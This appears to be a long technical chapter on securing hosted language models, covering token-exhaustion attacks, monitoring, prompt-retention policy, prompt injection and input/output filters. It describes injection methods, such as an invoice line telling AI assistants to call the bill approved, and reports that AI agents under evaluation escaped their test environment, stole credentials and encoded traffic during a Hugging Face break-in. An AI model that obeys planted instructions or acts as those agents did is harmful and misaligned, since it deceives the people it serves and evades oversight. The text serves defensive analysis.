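| Charge | $34.50 | $240.15 |
| Time to write one answer | 10 seconds | 533 seconds |
| Average places occupied in a batch | about 3 | about 148 |

The last row is the number of requests per second multiplied by the time each takes to answer. If a machine handles a batch of 60, the second customer needs about two and a half machines, while the insurer uses a twentieth of one. A limit on requests treats the two customers the same, and a limit on prompt length would restrict only the insurer. Price is a better guide but still understates the difference in load, because the second customer pays seven times as much but occupies about 53 times as many places.

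A token budget limits what each customer consumes. If each customer has a budget of a million output tokens an hour, the insurer uses less than a third of it and the other customer runs out after 62 answers. The gateway doesn't know how long an answer will be, so it should start by deducting the maximum length the request allows, then return the unused tokens when the answer is complete. If it deducts tokens only after an answer is complete, a customer can start all 1,000 requests before the first one counts against the budget.

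Some customers need long answers and pay for them, so a long answer is not in itself abuse. The budget protects other customers whatever the sender's motives. Because it limits what an account may do, this kind of overload is also conventional, although the limit has to count tokens instead of requests.

An attacker can increase the computing time a request uses by making the model write a longer answer. In *Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts to keep open-weight models writing. The answers were 2 to 13 times longer than normal and reached more than 90 per cent of the maximum length. The method requires access to a model's weights, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could do the same to a closed service.

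*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to slow down a model without having access to it or even an account. The attacker places difficult, irrelevant puzzles in documents that an application might look up. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, then work on the puzzles as well as the user's question. The slowdown was up to 18 times on one set of questions and up to 46 times on another. The answers still fitted the user's question, so the user might notice only the delay.

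If a document of this kind made the insurer's model write 46 times its usual 300 tokens, the answer would cost about 21 cents instead of less than half a cent. One such letter would hardly matter, but if the text were on a public web page that the assistant consulted for every question, the insurer would pay about $405 a day on top of its usual $69. The account and the prompts belong to an honest customer, and a budget alone would cut that customer off. A maximum answer length limits the waste, but if it is too low, it will also cut off answers to hard questions.

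### Wrong answers at normal speed

A wrong answer can take as long and use as many tokens as a right one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of people using the company's coding tool in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third sometimes made the system choose the wrong tokens.

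Users complained, but Anthropic's tests did not show the decline clearly, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs also affected different hardware at different rates, so some users had serious problems while others had none. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

Nobody attacked Anthropic in this case, but an attacker could cause the same symptoms by changing a model's settings or replacing it with a cheaper one. Operators can check for these symptoms by regularly sending the live service questions with known answers. This works best for large drops in answer quality. If a fault spoils 0.8 per cent of answers, a test of 100 questions has a 45 per cent chance of missing it. Recomputing a sample of answers on a trusted machine is a stricter check, and it can also help detect stolen weights.

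### The break-in at Hugging Face

When monitoring records an attack, someone still has to recognise it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and used them to move between internal systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face first described the intrusion.

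According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring used a language model to separate important security records from routine noise. The system flagged the break-in after connecting several records, none of which revealed it alone.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a later, more detailed account, in which the agents were active for four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. Several security tools produced signals, but the alerts had too low a priority and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. About two thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions took place on Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

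A simple search of the logs afterwards found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic. Staff had to reproduce the encoding to find the rest. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own machines. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. Using its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need it.

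The break-in was conventional by the test used here because it relied on software flaws and credentials with too many permissions. Because of a configuration mistake, one shared credential gave the agents administrative control of several groups of machines. The records that revealed the attack were also the kind that ordinary security tools collect. Token counts for model queries would probably have shown little.

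### Abuse that appears only across requests

Some abuse of a model can be detected only by looking across many requests. A user might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets an answer. Each attempt may look like a harmless failure, but hundreds of near-copies from one account are suspicious. If each version has a 1 per cent chance of success and the chances are independent, 300 versions have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

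Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses this example to justify a policy, begun on 9 June 2026, of keeping all prompts and answers for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days. The policy included business customers whose prompts and answers Anthropic had previously not stored, an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic argued that it could recognise espionage and extortion campaigns only by analysing many requests together.

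The August Risk Report adds a second argument for retaining prompts, which the rud.is summary considers the more grounded one. Attackers had used customers' stolen accounts and keys to target those customers' own systems, data or employees. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. In such cases, keeping a customer's prompts helps protect that customer.

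Old records also let operators check for harm after a control fails. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its traffic from human feedback vendors, about 133 million exchanges, without the filters that block dangerous biological content. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so the lack of warnings was not evidence that the traffic was safe. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it could check for misuse only because it had kept the transcripts. It ran a new filter over them and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

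But these arguments don't all require keeping the text of prompts. The thefts that CrowdStrike and KPMG describe would stand out in records of times, addresses, models and token counts, which an operator can keep without storing any of a policyholder's letter. The rate of requests can also reveal an attack. In a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic investigated, the attackers' AI made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, far faster than human hackers could work. A high request rate is weaker evidence now that honest customers also run agents that work at machine speed. The case for keeping text is strongest when an attack is slow or uses a normal number of tokens, because then only the content would reveal it.

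### The case against keeping prompts

Thirty days of stored prompts are also worth stealing. At 2,000 questions a day, a provider would hold about 60,000 of the insurer's prompts at any time, many of them containing letters about accidents and illnesses. If the provider stores no prompts, an intruder can't steal them from its archive.

Such thefts have already happened. The break-in at NEAR AI exposed stored chats and API keys in logs. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. An attacker could use the keys from either set of logs for further thefts. Operators can reduce this risk by removing keys before they write a log, and by storing text separately from the performance records that many engineers need to see.

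Under Anthropic's June policy, staff could not read stored conversations by default. Only a few approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. The company deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise. These safeguards limit misuse by employees, but customers still have to trust Anthropic to carry them out.

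Many customers objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the policy overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, and that they could opt out only by using other models. Some businesses must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, whatever the provider promises to do with them.

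Both major American providers have since proposed ways to look for patterns without keeping readable copies. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that sends the company a narrow safety signal but not the prompts or answers behind it. The prompts and answers stay on the customer's machines, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys the customer controls.

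In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar arrangement, in which businesses can keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, so Anthropic's staff do not need to read the text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must then find staff to handle the warnings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* adds that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

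Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until its new system was ready. The company's argument implies that slow attacks in that traffic would be harder to detect.

Warning the customer makes sense when a thief is using the customer's key, since the customer has good reason to act, but it makes less sense when the customer is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the person it is about. A large bank probably has a security team that would investigate an employee for misuse, but a company set up to misuse the model would not investigate.

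## Prompt injection and how it differs from other injection attacks

Monitoring an account can expose a customer who misuses a model or a thief who has the customer's key. It helps much less against prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. An honest customer may send that text without knowing it is there.

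The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, when the usual examples involved users typing instructions into an application's text box. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues published the first study of instructions hidden in web pages, emails and other outside material.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. Suppose the insurer runs a public chatbot whose system prompt tells it not to quote prices. A visitor who tells it to ignore that rule and quote a price of one dollar is attempting a direct injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines direct injection as a user's attempt to override instructions from the system or the developer, which rank above the user's own.

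In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves instructions in content the model will read while working for somebody else. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as possible carriers. The hidden line in the policyholder's letter is an indirect injection because the policyholder wrote it and the claims handler's request delivered it to the model.

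A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to break rules that its developer trained into it, for example by presenting a request for help with a weapon as research for a novel. A direct injection targets the rules of one application instead. If an insurer's chatbot is tricked into quoting a price of one dollar, it breaks the insurer's rule but none of the model's. A single message can attempt both a jailbreak and a direct injection.

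An operator can suspend a user who keeps trying jailbreaks. In an indirect injection, however, the account involved belongs to the victim, so suspending it would only add to the harm.

### An invoice with a note to the assistant

Suppose a garage repairs a policyholder's car and emails the insurer an invoice for $1,840. A claims handler asks the assistant to summarise it. Under the list of parts, somebody at the garage has added a line asking AI assistants to describe the invoice as already approved. The line adds about 15 tokens to a 10,000-token prompt.

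| Check | Why the invoice passes |
|---|---|
| Email authentication | The message really does come from the garage |
| Malware scan | The file contains text and no code |
| Firewall | The request comes from the insurer's address and goes to port 443 |
| API key and token budget | The key is valid and the insurer is within its budget |
| Permissions | The application may submit documents and ask for summaries |
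| Software version | The engine has every available update |
| Usage baseline | The request is of normal size, in office hours, to the usual model |
| Egress rules | The only outgoing traffic is the answer to the insurer |

If the model follows the line, the handler reads that the garage replaced a bumper for $1,840 and that the insurer has already approved the bill. The summary is otherwise correct. If any of the checks were strict enough to stop this invoice, it would also stop honest ones, because the request differs from an honest one only in the meaning of a few words.

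The injected words don't have to form a command. Alice, a company that sells AI security, tested eight models in the role of a company's internal legal assistant. An outside party submitted a cover memo for the assistant to summarise, and the memo contained a false claim that the company had waived legal privilege, which keeps a lawyer's advice confidential. Seven of the eight models included the confidential analysis in their summaries. A search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would have found nothing in the memo.

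### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the insurer's website has a box for a policy number and builds its query by inserting the visitor's text into a line of SQL. A visitor can type characters that end the policy number and start a new command, and the database will run it. This is SQL injection, and a successful attack may return every customer's records or erase them.

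Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The website first sends the database a command with an empty slot for the policy number, and that text alone determines what the database will do. The visitor's input then goes into the slot, where the database can only compare it with stored policy numbers. If the visitor types a command, the database looks for a policy with that text as its number and finds none. This works however the attacker words the input, because nobody has to recognise it as an attack.

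Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, since in both attacks something that should be data acts as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. He found that many security professionals with web application experience made the comparison, and he worries that they will expect a similar fix.

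### Instructions and data in one sequence

The argument that no such cure exists starts from the fact that the system prompt, the handler's question and the invoice all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. The application can put markers around the invoice, and software can ensure that nothing inside the invoice counts as a marker, so the boundary between trusted and untrusted text can be exact.

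The separation between instructions and data is hard to enforce in a language model. A database never executes what is in the slot, but a language model has no equivalent step. To produce each token of the summary, it uses the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens, including those of the invoice, and it couldn't summarise the invoice otherwise. The markers are tokens too, so they make the model more likely to treat the text between them as data but can't guarantee that it will. David C cites work by Microsoft in which this kind of marking made injection harder.

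A stricter program in front of the model couldn't separate instructions from data either, because whether a sentence is an instruction depends on its meaning and on what the user wants. The garage's invoice also includes requests that the insurer pay within 30 days and quote a reference number. If the handler wants a summary, the assistant should report these requests without acting on them. But it should act on them if the handler asks it to prepare the payment as the invoice directs, so no fixed rule about the words can be right in both cases.

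David C concludes that prompt injection will probably "never be properly mitigated in the same way" as SQL injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. For example, the assistant can read the insurer's claims database, which the garage can't access. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for, but a model can't make that check reliably because it reads the garage's text and the handler's in one sequence.

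OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The argument is persuasive about guarantees, but it is little help in estimating how often attacks succeed. A human clerk also reads instructions and data the same way, with no fixed rule for telling them apart, yet most clerks wouldn't approve an invoice just because it had "treat this as approved" written on it. Fraudsters do fool clerks, but it takes effort and often fails, and companies manage the risk. A model could in principle become as hard to fool as a careful clerk, or harder. The argument also applies only to current designs, and somebody may yet build a model that handles trusted and untrusted text separately.

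### Training models to rank their sources

Developers try to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system's and developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from documents or tools has no authority of its own. If an instruction in the garage's invoice conflicts with the handler's request, the model should carry out the request.

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes malicious instructions, to teach them to resist those instructions while still completing the legitimate task. Both aims are necessary because a model that ignored every document would be safe from indirect injection but unable to do tasks such as summarising invoices.

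A model can also become overcautious in ways that tests miss. *SecFid*, a project at the University of Illinois, gives the example of a model translating product reviews into Spanish. One review contains a sentence telling the reader to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. If the model outputs only that the product is terrible, the attack has worked. If it translates the sentence along with the rest, it has completed the task correctly. If it leaves the sentence out, the attack has failed but the translation is incomplete.

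*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note from the same project, explains that most evaluations check whether the model executed the injected instruction and whether its response remained useful. A model that silently drops the instruction can pass both checks. The handler would receive an accurate summary of the garage's invoice but never learn that somebody had tried to manipulate the model. If the model also dropped ordinary requests, the summary might omit the payment deadline.

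So some of the improvement in measured success rates could come from models that discard too much. Such over-discarding is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the newest models also do well on long tasks that require close attention to documents.

### Success rates in late 2026

In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of attacks, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79 per cent. Attacks succeeded about one eighteenth as often against Astra, which also resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol matched Astra's direct score but resisted only 97.13 per cent of indirect injections. If the test is representative, a company that picks the cheaper model would face nearly 14 times as many successful indirect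 attacks.

Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July, provides the strongest evidence against the pessimists. The Decoder reports that when the model was tested as a browser agent, which reads and operates web pages for a user, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". A few months earlier, VentureBeat had reported a hijacking rate of 31 per cent, before safeguards, for a browser agent running the previous model, Opus 4.8, in tests where professional attackers worked on 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training.

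The fall from 31 per cent to zero is hard to dismiss, although zero successes in 129 scenarios would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try. The result is also specific to Anthropic's own software, so safeguards outside the model may have contributed to it.

Outside organisations have tested the same generation of models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several model developers. In the contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI agent can be compromised*). Gray Swan now uses attacks from its contests as a benchmark. OpenAI tested Astra on 1,810 of them, covering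 coding, tool use and control of a computer.

Another security company, PromptArmor, built the *FrontierBreach* benchmark. The benchmark adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and checks whether the attacker achieves a goal such as stealing data or installing ransomware. PromptArmor based the attacks on ones its researchers had found in real products.

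| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks used | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated test | 1 | Written by an automated attacker | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's automated test | 1 | Written by an automated attacker | 2.87% | Cross |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | Prepared in advance | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | Prepared in advance | 8.5% | OpenAI |
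| Gemini 4 Carbon | Office tasks | 5 | Prepared in advance | 2.4% | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra | Office tasks | 5 | Prepared in advance | 7.6% | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Office tasks | 5 | Prepared in advance | 10.0% | PromptArmor |
| Claude Opus 5 | Office tasks | 5 | Prepared in advance | 10.0% | PromptArmor |
| Grok 4.5 | Office tasks | 5 | Prepared in advance | 91.4% | PromptArmor |

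(PromptArmor labels its results "k=5", which presumably means five runs of each task.)

Astra's three attack success rates range from 0.21 to 8.5 per cent. Much of the gap between the lowest and highest comes from the number of attempts. If every attempt in the Gray Swan test had the same independent chance of success, 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts would mean about 0.6 per cent per attempt. That is still nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's own test, although OpenAI gave Gray Swan a version of the model with safeguards enabled. This may be because OpenAI's test relies on GPT-Red, which it also trains the model against. For jailbreaks, OpenAI wrote half of its fixed test prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, but it describes no such split for prompt injection.

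The tests also differ on which model is safest. Opus 5 did better than Astra on the Gray Swan benchmark, while Astra did slightly better on PromptArmor's, though that difference is within the margin of error of about four percentage points. The gap between either of them and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be an accident of the test. An insurer choosing a model can use these figures to rule out the weakest ones, but not to reliably identify the best.

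Results for a single model can also differ widely between settings. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in a restricted coding environment, and none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The insurer's assistant, which reads letters and looks things up, does not closely resemble either setting.

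A real attacker can also change an attack after seeing it fail. The Gray Swan and PromptArmor tests used prepared attacks, which don't adapt in this way. Gray Swan's Shade tool does adapt its attacks, and VentureBeat reports that it succeeded on 7.03 per cent of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding tasks, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards. In 2025, researchers designed attacks specifically for 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, though many of the 12 had looked almost impenetrable against fixed sets of attacks.

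### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. At the 0.21 per cent rate that OpenAI measured for Astra, the chance is 10 per cent in 50 attempts and 88 per cent in about 1,000.

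Results for an older model show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38 per cent within 10 attempts and 99 per cent within 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent. This is probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others, so most of the early successes came from the easy ones and further attempts on the rest achieved little. The formula can therefore exaggerate the benefit of repeated attempts against a single target, although an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than one who repeats a fixed set of attacks.

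How many attempts an attacker gets depends on whether the defender can see them. A garage that sent the insurer 50 versions of the same invoice would attract attention. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their early failures may leave traces. But the garage could also open its own account with the model's provider and practise there, so that the insurer would see only the final version. This practice is less useful if the attacker doesn't know the insurer's system prompt or what tools its assistant has.

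An attacker who doesn't care which company is fooled needs only one attempt at each. If somebody sends the same invoice to 10,000 companies, and each company's assistant has a 0.21 per cent chance of following the instructions in it, about 21 assistants will follow them on average. The average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but if all the companies use the same model, the actual number could easily be zero or several hundred. Each victim's loss depends on what its assistant is allowed to do, and David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

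## Filters that read prompts and answers

The garage's invoice passed every check on its way to the model because none of the checks analyzed the meaning of its text. AI firewalls are meant to add such a check, blocking prompts or answers that they classify as attacks or leaks. Akamai's *Protect your AI apps* describes a typical product, which checks prompts for injected instructions and answers for sensitive data and offensive language.

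A network firewall mostly filters traffic by address and port. A web application firewall is more like a prompt filter, because it reads the contents of web requests and compares them with known attack patterns, such as the characters that end a policy number and start a new SQL command. The garage's line about an approved invoice doesn't match any of these patterns.

AI firewalls also differ from the model's own refusals. Developers train refusals into the weights, so refusals depend on the same computation that the attacker is trying to manipulate. A filter is a separate program with its own settings, so an operator can tighten it without retraining the model, and it may block a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. The filter can also log each block, whereas the gateway handles a refusal like any other answer.

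### Where a filter can sit

| Position | What the filter would read at the insurer | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A visitor's message to the public chatbot | Jailbreaks and direct injections |
| Retrieved document | The policyholder's letter or the garage's invoice | Indirect injections |
| Tool result | A record from the claims database | Instructions that someone planted in the record |
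| Answer | The summary on its way to the claims handler | Forbidden content and leaked secrets |

A filter on answers would probably miss the false date in the policyholder's case, because "The claim arrived on time" is a normal sentence for a claims assistant to write. The filter would need the real date to detect the error.

Cloudflare, which runs a large network in front of other companies' websites, sells a filter that works with any model. Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that the filter runs several checks on a prompt at once, so the delay is only as long as the slowest check. One check looks for personal data, and another uses Meta's Llama Guard 3 model to look for unsafe topics. Customers write rules that act on the results, for example to block all unsafe prompts or only log some kinds. The log holds the results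 but not the prompt, so it doesn't become another store of policyholders' letters. When Radwan and Deschamps wrote, the filter did not yet check answers.

If a check takes more than two seconds, Cloudflare's product relies on whichever checks have finished. This keeps the application fast, but a prompt can go through without a full inspection. An operator who would rather delay an answer than skip a check needs a setting that waits for every check to finish.

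### Four designs and their costs

Pattern rules search for fixed phrases or formats. They take almost no time and work well for secrets with a known format, such as an API key that begins with "sk-", but work badly when detection depends on what the text means. Radwan and Deschamps describe keyword lists as easy to bypass and insensitive to context.

A small trained classifier learns from labelled examples to give each text a score. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for instance, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million weights. The larger version had an average delay of 44 milliseconds in tests at eBay (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026, *From Detection to Decision*). It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the insurer's 10,000-token prompt needs 20 passes. If the filter flags a prompt whenever any segment scores too high, and each harmless segment has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing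 so, it will flag 18 per cent of harmless prompts of this length.

The third design uses a second language model as a judge. The operator gives it a document and asks, for example, whether the text is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't request. Lan and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.5, took an average of 3.9 seconds per check, including network delays. If the insurer's assistant looks up ten records one after another and the judge checks each, the claims handler waits about 39 seconds longer. The small classifier would add less than half a second in total. The judge reads its instructions and the attacker's text in one sequence, so an attacker can try to inject instructions into the judge too.

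A probe reads the served model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion weights over the same text needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also notes that probes save computation by reusing activations the model has already produced.

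Only whoever runs the model can read its activations, so the insurer can't put a probe on a model it rents. Probes are also inflexible. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies one fixed policy to one model, whereas an operator can give a judge a new policy by rewriting its instructions.

### Why streamed answers are hard to check

At 30 tokens per second, the model takes 10 seconds to write a 300-token answer. If the filter checks only complete answers, the application can show the text as it arrives, but the handler may then read something harmful before the filter has checked it. The application can instead hold the text until the check is done, but then the handler waits 10 seconds for the first word. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a filter for streamed answers, describes this dilemma.

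Checking the answer while the model writes it avoids both problems, but the filter has to judge unfinished text. For example, an answer that begins by explaining how insurers recognise staged accidents might go on to help a claims handler detect fraud or help a fraudster stage an accident.

*SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence while the model writes the next one, and it releases only the sentences that pass. If the first sentence has 20 tokens, the handler waits about two thirds of a second for the model to write it, plus the time for the check. Other filters score every token. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) lets the operator set how many harmful tokens must appear before the filter stops the answer. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets the user see more of a harmful answer.

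Filters that score tokens tend to stop answers too early. *NExT-Guard* (2026) had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers and compared those points with where filters stepped in. Two existing filters often stopped an answer before anything harmful had appeared, which the paper attributes partly to keywords. Another reason, according to *HaloGuard 2.0*, is that nearly every harmful answer in typical training data is harmful from its first token, so a filter can score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer.

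To deal with this, Cunningham and colleagues changed how they trained their probe. Suppose two training answers share a harmless opening and only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50 per cent score for the opening, because half of the examples that begin that way are labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful, so it could score the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't stop an answer.

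*PGuard* (2026) uses activations from prefill to assess the prompt before the answer begins, then scores each token during decode. It can send anything it flags to a slower model for a second check.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless requests (its false-positive rate). The filter then raises 950 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

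| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 950 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 950 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 950 | 48.7% |

If staff spend two minutes on each alarm, the provider needs about 420 people working eight-hour days at the highest false-positive rate and 8 at the lowest. Automatic blocking saves this staff time, but at a 1 per cent false-positive rate the filter blocks 100,000 harmless requests a day, including about 20 of the insurer's 2,000 questions. Catching every attack instead of 95 per cent would add only 50 true alarms, so the provider has much more to gain from reducing false positives.

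The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests were attacks, about 49 per cent of alarms would be real even at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Filters look better in tests than in use partly because attacks are more common in tests. Attacks made up 88.2 per cent of the examples in Lan and colleagues' test, a mixture they warn doesn't reflect real traffic.

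### What independent tests found

Most filters produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the filter flags the text. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. A detection rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 prompt-injection filters and two judges. Its harmless examples included tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate tasks for AI agents, and material from BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks. Lan and colleagues tested four filters on 47,611 examples from several collections. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 families of jailbreaks to test filters that read a model's internal states. All the thresholds in this table were set to target a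 false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Filter | Test data | Attacks caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | AgentDojo | 82.2% | Liu |
| Horizon-Labs | BIPIA | 37.7% | Liu |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 2.1% | Liu |
| PIGuard | BIPIA | 95.1% | Liu |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | AgentDojo | 69.4% | Liu |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | BIPIA | 10.4% | Liu |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | Four collections | 1.2% | Lan and colleagues |
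| GPT-5.5 as judge | Four collections | 8.4% | Lan and colleagues |
| Best internal-state filter | 12 jailbreak families | 41.6% | Tehabsim and colleagues |

Prompt Guard 2 caught between 1.2 and 69.4 per cent of attacks. Much of this range probably comes from the test data. About 86 per cent of Lan and colleagues' attacks came from BIPIA, on which Prompt Guard 2 also did badly in Liu's test. Nearly all their harmless examples came from a collection that includes harmless prompts resembling attacks. A filter needs a high threshold to let 99 per cent of such prompts through, which makes it miss more attacks. Lan and colleagues' figures may therefore be too low for ordinary traffic. Liu's figures are somewhat high because Liu set each threshold using the same harmless examples that the test scored.

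PIGuard's results depend on its training. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in its training data, though none of the attacks used in the test. Mozilla.ai had concluded from a 2025 comparison using BIPIA that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, did best on both sets of agent tasks, although Liu found none of the tests' attacks in its training data. Training a filter on the kind of text it will read seems to matter more than training it on a particular attack.

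Liu also found that the filters, at their default thresholds, flagged anywhere from zero to more than 90 per cent of harmless tool results. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1 per cent of harmless results on AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69.1 per cent of tasks, because one false alarm is enough to stop a task. It flagged only 1.2 per cent of ordinary business emails, so testing it on emails would not have revealed the problem. The insurer could check for this without any attacks, by running a day's harmless letters and database records through the filter and counting the alarms.

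All these tests used fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt to a particular filter get past it more often, so the detection rates are upper limits.

### How thresholds flatter results

Suppose a filter scores harmless customer chats up to 0.3 and attacks in those chats from 0.4 to 0.6. It scores harmless computer code up to 0.7 and attacks in code at least 0.8. A tester who sets the threshold at 0.35 for chats and 0.75 for code will report perfect results on both. But a live service that receives both has to use one threshold. At 0.35, the filter may flag a lot of harmless code, and at 0.75 it misses every attack in the chats.

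Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, criticise this practice in their evaluation of a commercial filter. They apply one threshold, with a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent, to 16 datasets. But they adjust the threshold to each dataset for some comparisons with competitors, which they acknowledge slightly overstates the filter's performance. Their headline score combines the share of attacks the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are real. Their data contain so many attacks that a filter that flagged everything would score 84.4 per cent.

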